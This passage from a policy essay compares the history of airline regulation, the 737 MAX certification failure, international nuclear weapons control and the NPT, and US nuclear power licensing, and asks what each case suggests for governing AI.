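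Airlines wanted the economic controls too. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how the industry, which depended on airmail subsidies, obtained protection in 1938 from what it called destructive competition. The CAB let the sixteen existing main airlines keep their routes. It admitted no new national airline in the next forty years, although traffic grew by around 15 per cent a year. To enter a competitor's route, an airline had to show that the competitor would not suffer. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of the hundred busiest routes, and two airlines together did so on another 57.

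This regulatory settlement lasted for decades, and policy feedback helped to maintain it. The main airlines were protected from new competitors, and their unions could bargain for higher wages because fares would cover them. Small towns kept unprofitable flights because the CAB rewarded airlines for serving them by granting lucrative routes elsewhere. Passengers paid for all this through their fares, but the airlines lost much of the profit because they could not compete on price and so competed by flying more often with emptier planes.

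Passengers could not easily tell what flights would have cost without the CAB, but airlines that flew within a single state provided a comparison. The CAB had no power over them, and some state regulators were more lenient. In the mid-1970s Southwest, which then flew only within Texas, charged $25 from Dallas to San Antonio during working hours and $15 at night and on weekends, while the federal fare was $37.

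The economist Theodore Keeler used data from a Californian carrier, Pacific Southwest Airways, to estimate what the big airlines would have charged without the CAB. Congress's auditors, the GAO, extended the estimate to the whole country in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) and concluded that fares between 1969 and 1974 had been 22 to 52 per cent too high, which cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. They warned that the figures were approximate and that cheaper flights would have been more crowded and, on some routes, less frequent.

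The CAB had meanwhile lost public sympathy. By 1974 it had phased out popular discount fares, including youth fares, just as inflation and the fuel crisis were pushing prices up. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School, Senator Edward Kennedy was looking that year for something his subcommittee could investigate, and the law professor Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested the CAB. President Gerald Ford's *Airline Regulatory Reform* (1975) asked Congress to change a system that "protects industry interests instead of the public interest". When Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977) debated the proposed reform, Kennedy claimed support from both parties and from within the industry. United, the largest airline, had come to favour deregulation because the CAB kept it from expanding. The CAB itself told the GAO that the system no longer served the public.

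The Airline Deregulation Act passed the Senate by 83 votes to 9 and the House by 363 to 8. It phased out the controls over several years, and the CAB closed at the start of 1985. Policy feedback alone would not have predicted the end of the controls, because many beneficiaries were still well organised. But the cheap intrastate flights made the cost of protection obvious, and the airlines were no longer united in defending it.

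Deregulation has lasted. Borenstein and Rose acknowledge volatile profits and the market power of dominant airlines but see little reason to question deregulation. American airlines still have some protection from foreign competition, since foreign airlines may not carry passengers between American cities.

Critics feared that price competition would make airlines skimp on maintenance. Savage found that deaths per passenger-mile kept falling along their earlier trend, at least until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s. Accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980, which he attributes to a pause in safety technology. He estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 more aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives by getting people to fly instead of drive. Congress could abolish the CAB without disturbing the safety system because the FAA had taken over safety rules in 1958 and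 the NTSB had taken over accident investigation in 1967.

### The 737 MAX

The safety regime failed badly over Boeing's 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

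Regulators had delegated work to outsiders since 1927, when they appointed 57 doctors to examine pilots. By the 2010s Boeing employees were approving much of the company's own design work on the FAA's behalf, because the agency lacked the staff or expertise to check everything itself. During testing, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

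After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA grounded it two days after China, when most other regulators had already done so.

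In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA full information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine a company that pressures them. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical features.

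The regime corrected the specific fault. Flight recorders helped investigators identify the cause within months, and when the MAX returned to American service at the end of 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and pilots had trained in simulators for its failure. Boeing, the airlines and the pilots' unions argued about how much the FAA should delegate, but none of them tried to replace the system.

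Oversight of Boeing's factories remained weak. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems. The FAA's reliance on companies that know more than it does is an old weakness. Savage notes that a former inspector general of the Transportation Department accused the agency of lax certification in 1997.

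### How far the case applies to AI

A plane crash is hard to hide, and investigators can usually find its cause from the wreckage and recorders. Many harms from AI are harder to see. If a hiring model wrongly rejects qualified people, each applicant knows only about their own rejection. Even when the harm is obvious, engineers often cannot explain why a large neural network produced a particular output.

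Airlines and AI developers also have different incentives. A crash frightens passengers away from other airlines too, so each airline benefits when its competitors are safe. Some buyers of AI, such as hospitals and banks, also need a product they can trust. But an AI system can satisfy its user while harming somebody else, as when a fraudster uses it to write convincing messages. In such cases, the developer has much less commercial reason to ask for regulation.

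Type certification suits products that change slowly. Boeing still builds versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967, whereas AI companies replace their models within months and customers use each one for many purposes. ICAO's method of amending annexes would be easier to copy, since an AI treaty could contain general duties and leave the technical details to a council. However, a government would find it harder to keep out foreign software than to stop a foreign aircraft that fails the standards from landing.

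Aviation also learned from accidents that killed thousands of people over a century. Learning about AI this way would be unacceptable if a single failure could be catastrophic, so aviation's confidential reporting of near misses may be a more useful model than its crash investigations. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning for AI regulators, because they too would depend on developers for much of the testing and expertise.

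### The five questions for safety and for fares

| | Safety rules | Fare and route controls |
|---|---|---|
| How long until workable rules came? | 12 years from the first scheduled airline to the act of 1926 | 24 years from the first scheduled airline to the act of 1938 |
| How long did they last? | A century so far | 40 years, plus a short phase-out |
| What held them in place? | Airlines' need for public trust, and foreign recognition of certificates | Protected airlines, their unions and small towns |
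| What changed or broke them? | Congress reorganised them after the Grand Canyon collision and tightened them after the 737 MAX crashes | Intrastate airlines exposed the cost; both parties and finally the CAB turned against them |
| Did they do their job? | Largely, though better aircraft deserve part of the credit | They protected existing airlines, but passengers overpaid |

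## Nuclear weapons: failed international control and the later treaty

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. The proposal had failed by early 1947. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more modest but has lasted much longer. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them.

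### An international owner for uranium

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. A board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, did most of the work, largely following the ideas of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic weapons while rival countries ran their own atomic industries. In March, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive) instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

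The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would operate the mines and refineries, as well as the reactors and separation plants that made material suitable for explosives. It would also study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made a harmless activity dangerous. Countries and companies could still run research reactors, make radioactive isotopes and eventually generate power, using fuel leased from the Authority.

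This arrangement was meant to make cheating easy to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and inspectors would not have to work out whether a lawful mine was secretly diverting ore. The consultants accepted that a country might camouflage a single site, but thought a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would be too big to hide. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system collapsed.

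The plan relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding another isotope so that the fuel would still be useful for power but hard to turn into a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period for lessons about AI, calls the idea highly speculative. Other scientists criticised it as soon as the plan became public, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped.

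The order of the steps was delicate because only the United States had the bomb. Governments would first negotiate a charter, and the Americans would have to disclose some theory so that the others could follow the discussion. The new Authority would then survey and take control of the world's raw materials. The consultants left most of the remaining schedule to negotiation, including the date when the United States would give up its plants and bombs. In the chapter on the transition, also on Atomic Archive, they reassured American readers that the plants and bombs would stay on American soil in the meantime, leaving the country well placed if the plan broke down.

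### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, so he changed the plan, giving private companies a larger role in mining and insisting on punishment for violations. He presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto penalties in the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system was working.

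Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Some American critics also thought it was pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even with war, whatever the Security Council did. Wallace also objected to the order of the steps. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium reserves. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both its research and its reserves before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have walked away after the survey without losing much.

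Five days after Baruch's speech, Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to change its position over the next six months. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council.

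Joseph Stalin also had reasons to refuse. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Molotov suggested adding a call for permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, because the Americans were criticising its absence. Stalin agreed. This looks more like an effort to win the public argument than a change in his view of inspection. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

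The American commitment was not very firm either. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to keep the monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and any sequence of steps would have left one side vulnerable for a time. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power. This seems right, although historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

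### Why governments took the plan seriously

Nobody made such proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s, and the UN Charter put much weaker obligations on states. Zaidi and Dafoe give four reasons why officials considered the idea anyway. The public and many leaders believed that the next major war would destroy whole cities. The last war had discredited ordinary politics. Governments were already creating new institutions, including the United Nations, so one more was easier to imagine. And the atomic scientists, suddenly famous, organised to campaign for international control.

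Much of this support was shallow. Byrnes took up the cooperative approach only after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets. Baruch's team lost interest in international control once Moscow rejected their version of it. By the middle of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

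Secrecy also delayed planning. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviets in 1944, but few people could discuss the question until the bomb became public in August 1945. The first detailed American plan was ready only in March 1946, the month of Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech. Earlier preparation might have helped, though it would not have changed Stalin's mind. The practical lesson for anyone who hopes a shock will make strict controls on AI possible is to work out the details beforehand.

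### The bargain of 1968

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The superpowers' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) recounts how governments turned to partial measures and in 1957 created a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons.

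The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave those checks a wider legal basis. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, and all other members promise not to acquire them. In return, every member may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five must negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

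Members without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA verify all the nuclear material in their civil programmes. They declare the material, and inspectors compare the declarations with measurements, seals and camera records. No member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material involved. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections.

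Inspectors who check only declared material can miss secret work, and Iraq exploited this weakness. It belonged to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites, until its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where in 1992 they found discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium, but they could not make it stop its nuclear programme.

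The drafters had also included something like a sunset clause, which required the members to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more durable, but the non-nuclear members lost some leverage because they could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the five nuclear states failed to disarm.

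### Did the treaty stop the spread of weapons?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

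Supporters of the treaty regard this as a great success. The treaty gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and it made secret weapons programmes a breach of law that others could punish. But Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. He also feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and when the treaty took effect that year there were five, or six if Israel already had a weapon. The forecast was already wrong before the treaty could have done much, although the negotiations may have discouraged some governments.

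Sceptics think alliances, cost and pressure from the superpowers did more than the treaty to limit proliferation. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Sweden had largely abandoned its weapons research by the time it signed in 1968, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Countries that did not want a bomb also had little to lose by joining, so the low rate of proliferation among members partly reflects which countries joined.

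The two explanations overlap, as South Korea's case shows. South Korea explored a weapons programme in the 1970s, and the United States threatened their alliance and civil nuclear cooperation to stop it. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. American pressure probably mattered more than the treaty, but the treaty gave Washington a standard commitment to demand and gave the IAEA the right to check compliance. The superpowers' interest in limiting the number of nuclear states also explains why the treaty exists, and it probably would not have achieved much without them.

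### Arms control in 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their arsenals in 1972 through the SALT agreements. Later treaties brought deep cuts, but the United States left two important agreements, on missile defence in 2002 and on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, in force from 2011, was the last treaty that limited the two largest arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia offered to respect the limits for another year and was still urging Washington to consider the offer that spring.

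The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years or so to review it. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. The United States insisted on a sentence that said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the Iran conflict. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks the delegates still came remarkably close to agreement.

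Nuclear testing was another source of conflict. The United States accused China of conducting a banned test in 2020, and China replied that it was honouring its moratorium on tests. American diplomats also tried to remove language supporting the 1996 test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force. Most other countries resisted, and the language stayed in the final draft. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states cooperated more easily on disarmament, working together to delete specific commitments to reduce their arsenals.

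The treaty still had 191 members at the time of the conference (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). Delegates still expressed support for it and agreed to hold the next review in 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes this support as strong in words and weak in practice. The ban on new nuclear states still looks like a regulatory settlement, since hardly any member wants to abolish it. The disarmament half of the bargain does not look settled, and the resentment it causes could eventually weaken the ban.

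### What writers on AI take from the case

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in an American advantage. The treaty became possible when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will make a comparable deal on AI until they agree on what a stable balance would look like.

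That condition may be harder to meet for AI. A country that can retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from more warheads, so it can accept a limit, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Waiting for mutual vulnerability is also dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis occurred during the nineteen years between the first Soviet test and the treaty.

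Others focus on the materials. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce and which inspectors can measure. Advanced AI requires specialised chips, which few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that governments could control AI through chips much as they control the bomb through fissile material. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal adds a bargain like the treaty's, in which participating countries share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to countries that stay out.

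Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two problems with the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a trained model can be copied, unlike plutonium. The early nuclear record suggests a third problem, which is that governments relying on a scarce input can easily overestimate how long it will stay scarce for their rivals. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use what it had. The Soviet Union tested a bomb within a few years.

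States owned and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas AI is largely in private hands. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers tracked in 2022. An AI treaty could still make governments responsible for privately held technology, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear material anywhere under their jurisdiction. Economic dependence on AI is a greater obstacle than private ownership. Few industries depended on nuclear technology in 1946 or even in 1968, but businesses everywhere already use AI, so limits on it would meet far more opposition.

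Signore Galilei concludes that targeted, partial enforcement may be more feasible than a single international monopoly over a dangerous technology. The nuclear case supports that view, though partial measures came only after several countries had the bomb. A similar delay with AI would be a poor result for people who mainly fear the first dangerous system.

### The five questions for nuclear weapons

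| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Limits on American and Russian arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| How long until workable rules came? | 25 years from the first bombs to the treaty's entry into force in 1970 | 27 years from the first bombs to the SALT agreements of 1972 |
| How long did they last? | 56 years so far | From 1972 to February 2026, through a series of treaties |
| What held them in place? | Superpower interest, alliances, inspections and access to civil nuclear technology | Each side's ability to destroy the other, and the means to verify compliance |
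| What changed or broke them? | North Korea left; disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran blocked agreement at the last three reviews | American withdrawals, the war in Ukraine and the failure to replace New START |
| Did they do their job? | Largely on the spread of weapons, though its share of the credit is uncertain; poorly on disarmament | Partly: stockpiles fell steeply from the late 1980s, but the end of the Cold War explains much of the fall |

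## Nuclear power in the United States: decades of tightening rules and their recent loosening

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s that technology looked valuable. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, forecast that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. Their share reached about 20 per cent in the late 1980s and has stayed near that level. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

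Many people blame safety regulation for this, and some writers on AI see it as proof that ordinary rules can stop a powerful technology. But Congress has been trying to loosen those rules since 2019, and in 2025 the president ordered a wholesale revision of them.

### How licensing became stricter

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. A utility needed a construction permit and later an operating licence, and it could get the permit before the design was finished. For about the first fifteen years, the industry dealt with a friendly regulator and congressional committee.

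*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) uses archival licensing records to date the shift to tighter rules to about 1970, well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about Maryland's Calvert Cliffs plant, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to write its own environmental impact statement for each reactor. Licensing stopped for 18 months. The average review of a construction permit took 14 months before the ruling and 33 months for applications that arrived after it. For operating licences, the average rose from 21 months to 82.

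Critics also challenged the AEC over emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor core from melting if the normal cooling fails. Hearings on these systems began in 1972 and lasted a year and a half. The AEC then applied its new cooling rules to plants that already had licences, which was rare. By then it had lost much of its credibility, and Congress split it up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry, opened in January 1975.

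A fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, and a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Rothwell (1992) writes in *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* that these accidents and a rapidly changing industry overwhelmed the NRC's staff. After Three Mile Island, the agency paused licensing until February 1980.

Regulators issued some 230 construction permits for reactors in the 1960s and 1970s and rejected no applications, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project (2008). The group also found that public hearings delayed only two plants, because construction usually continued during the hearings. If regulation held back nuclear power, it did so mainly by raising the cost of plants that already had approval.

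### The regulatory ratchet

In a regulatory ratchet, regulators add rules after each scare or finding and seldom remove any. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the American think tank IFP, describes how this worked for reactors.

Tightening usually began with a danger that designers had overlooked. They did not consider earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault in California, or tornadoes until another applied to build where tornadoes were common. Regulators then worked out how the danger might damage a reactor, and required equipment to prevent the damage and backups in case that equipment failed. The staff published regulatory guides explaining what they would accept. These were not legally binding, but following them was the easiest way to get a licence. The number of guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

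Many new requirements also applied to plants under construction. Crews had to alter or remove finished work, and changing one system often meant changing others nearby. Because nobody could predict how much work a plant would need, builders worked under contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fee, which gave them little reason to economise. Even small changes were slow. At Diablo Canyon in California, if two components got in each other's way, an engineer had to evaluate the conflict and approve a new drawing before anyone could move either one. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times. A plant that took longer to build cost more in interest and was more likely to be unfinished when the next rule arrived.

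Loosening a rule was much harder than adding one. In 1990 the NRC proposed to exempt from regulation materials that would expose a person to no more than one millirem of radiation a year. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources. Critics warned that companies would throw dangerous waste into ordinary landfills. Five states banned such waste from their landfills, dozens of environmental groups sued, and the NRC suspended the policy.

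The government tried to stop rules from changing during construction. From the 1990s a utility could submit a complete design and receive one licence to build and operate the plant. But in 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand an aircraft strike, and Westinghouse had to redesign the containment building of its AP1000 reactor seven years after applying for approval. The single licence also made construction less flexible, because builders needed permission to depart from the approved design. Utilities began four AP1000s, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The owners of the South Carolina reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

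### How much of the cost was due to regulation?

AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the cost of American reactors at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants completed after Three Mile Island. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Construction times rose from 40–60 months to 150–200 months.

As the rules multiplied, the market for electricity also worsened. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study for Congress, reports that demand for electricity grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6 per cent over the next decade. Utilities had planned for the old rate and ended up with far more capacity than they needed. Their credit ratings fell just as they had to borrow heavily. They cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, and 40 per cent of all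 American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

High interest rates made delays especially expensive. If a utility spends money at a steady rate during construction and pays 10 per cent interest, the interest adds about 30 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and about 93 per cent if it takes twelve. The cost of a rule that delays construction therefore depends partly on the interest rate.

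Coal plants are a rough comparison because they faced the same weak demand and expensive credit. Utilities cancelled fewer than half as many coal plants as reactors and were still planning new coal plants in the early 1980s. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a coal plant had risen about threefold since 1971, compared with more than fivefold for a reactor. Something besides the economy was therefore hurting nuclear power specifically. Regulation is an obvious possible cause, but reactors also took longer to build, so high interest rates added more to their cost.

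*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in cost. Workers came to install 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour. Productivity was falling throughout the construction industry, but five to six times faster at nuclear sites, with a steep drop just after Three Mile Island.

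Either new safety rules or bad management could produce this pattern. In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials or tools, 8 hours to overcrowding or waiting for other crews, and nearly 6 hours to redoing work. Only the redone work points directly to changing rules, although rule changes could also disrupt deliveries and schedules.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also tracked the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, up to 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase to safety checks that interrupted construction. IFP mistakenly applies that figure to whole plants between 1976 and 1988, when the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost. Even for the containment building, 30 per cent may understate the effect of regulation, because the researchers counted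 redesigns and falling morale separately, and regulation probably caused some of both.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared the overnight construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, costs rose much more steeply in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors instead of developing its own, and a single company designs, builds and runs its plants. Lovering et al. conclude that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive over time.

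Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, reject that conclusion. They object that overnight costs exclude interest, which is a large part of the cost of a slow project. They add that costs rose from the 1970s in almost every country in the data, and that South Korea's figures come from the national utility without an independent audit. Their point about interest is decisive for judging whether reactors were a good investment, but it matters less for explaining why the construction work itself became more expensive.

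The doubts about the Korean figures are reasonable, but South Korea's export record gives the figures some support. According to IFP, South Korea's national utility built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates for about 25 per cent more than planned, whereas Vogtle cost more than double its budget. The fourth Emirati reactor cost half as much as the first, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that in the United States later copies of the same design cost more than early ones.

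South Korea, like every other country with reactors, follows the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, which critics often blame for American costs. So strict safety goals do not by themselves make reactors unaffordable. Changing requirements during construction probably did more damage in the United States, where dozens of utilities each built their own version of a plant. Weak demand would have ended many projects anyway. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how much nuclear power the United States would have built under stable rules.

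Some evidence suggests that the stricter reviews improved safety. Benson found that a 1 per cent longer review of a reactor's operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reportable safety problems once the reactor was running. At that rate, the increase in review time from 21 to 82 months would correspond to about 42 per cent fewer problems. This is a correlation, and longer reviews of construction permits showed no such benefit. Utilities also often used coal instead, which causes far more deaths per unit of electricity through air pollution, and that harm counts against any safety gain.

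### Could regulation stop AI in the same way?

Tightening rules made new reactors uneconomic in the United States, which finished no reactor begun after 1978 until 2023, while other industries kept growing. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger suggests that someone told in 1978 about this gap in reactor building might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. He thinks a similar future is plausible for AI.

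He was answering people who thought a lasting halt to AI would require something much more drastic. Matthew Barnett, for example, argued that an indefinite pause would probably fail without "a worldwide police state". The worry is that research would move to countries with weaker rules, and better algorithms would eventually let someone build a dangerous system on a personal computer. Nora Belrose feared that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny.

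Heninger replies that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters seldom move abroad intact when regulation shuts them down. Preventing an invention is therefore easier than preventing others from copying it. AI also depends on specialised chips from very few companies, and its algorithms would improve more slowly if money and talent went elsewhere.

Barnett and Heninger disagree less than they seem to. Barnett accepts that an ordinary regulatory ratchet might hold AI back for 50 years, but argues that holding it back for a thousand would take something more drastic. Heninger admits that most of his historical examples lasted only about 50 years. He doubts that a police state would last a thousand years either, because each generation would have to be persuaded to keep it.

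The nuclear case shows that Heninger's outcome is possible, in the form of a pause lasting a few decades. How likely it is remains unclear, because he chose cases in which somebody held back. American regulation also didn't stop nuclear power worldwide. South Korea and China kept building reactors, although Heninger points out that their designs derive from types from before 1970. A similar pattern in AI might reassure someone who fears only more advanced systems, but not someone who fears the spread of existing models.

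AI also differs from nuclear power in how soon it earns money and how easily it can be replaced. A utility spent ten years or more on a reactor before selling any electricity from it, and could sell the same product from a coal plant. An AI company can earn money from a model within months of training it, and its customers may have no close substitute. So more companies would lose more from a halt to AI, and they would notice the loss sooner.

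Public fear of nuclear power was also unusual. People associated reactors with the bomb and with invisible radiation, and opponents could contest individual plants in hearings and in court. AI worries many people, but those who use it every day may be reluctant to give it up. But nuclear regulation tightened years before Three Mile Island, which suggests that organised opposition can lead to stricter rules without a disaster.

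Cheaper surveillance also weakens the comparison. Inspectors could hardly miss a reactor under construction, so the nuclear case offers little evidence about enforcing rules on activity that is easy to hide. If governments could track chips and data centres cheaply, they might enforce a limit on AI without policing everyone, but the same technology would also make the police state Barnett describes cheaper to run.

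Heninger responds to the argument that AI is too profitable to stop. Policymakers hear grand promises about many technologies, as they did about nuclear power, and cannot easily tell which are true, so they may not treat AI's benefits as certain. This is a good point about a technology that is still mostly a promise, but it becomes weaker as voters and businesses come to depend on AI and can judge its value for themselves.

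### The loosening since 2019

Congress began to change the nuclear rules before the AI boom. A 2019 law required the NRC to write licensing rules for new types of reactor by the end of 2027. The existing rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs needed exemptions. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency finished the new rules in March 2026, more than a year early.

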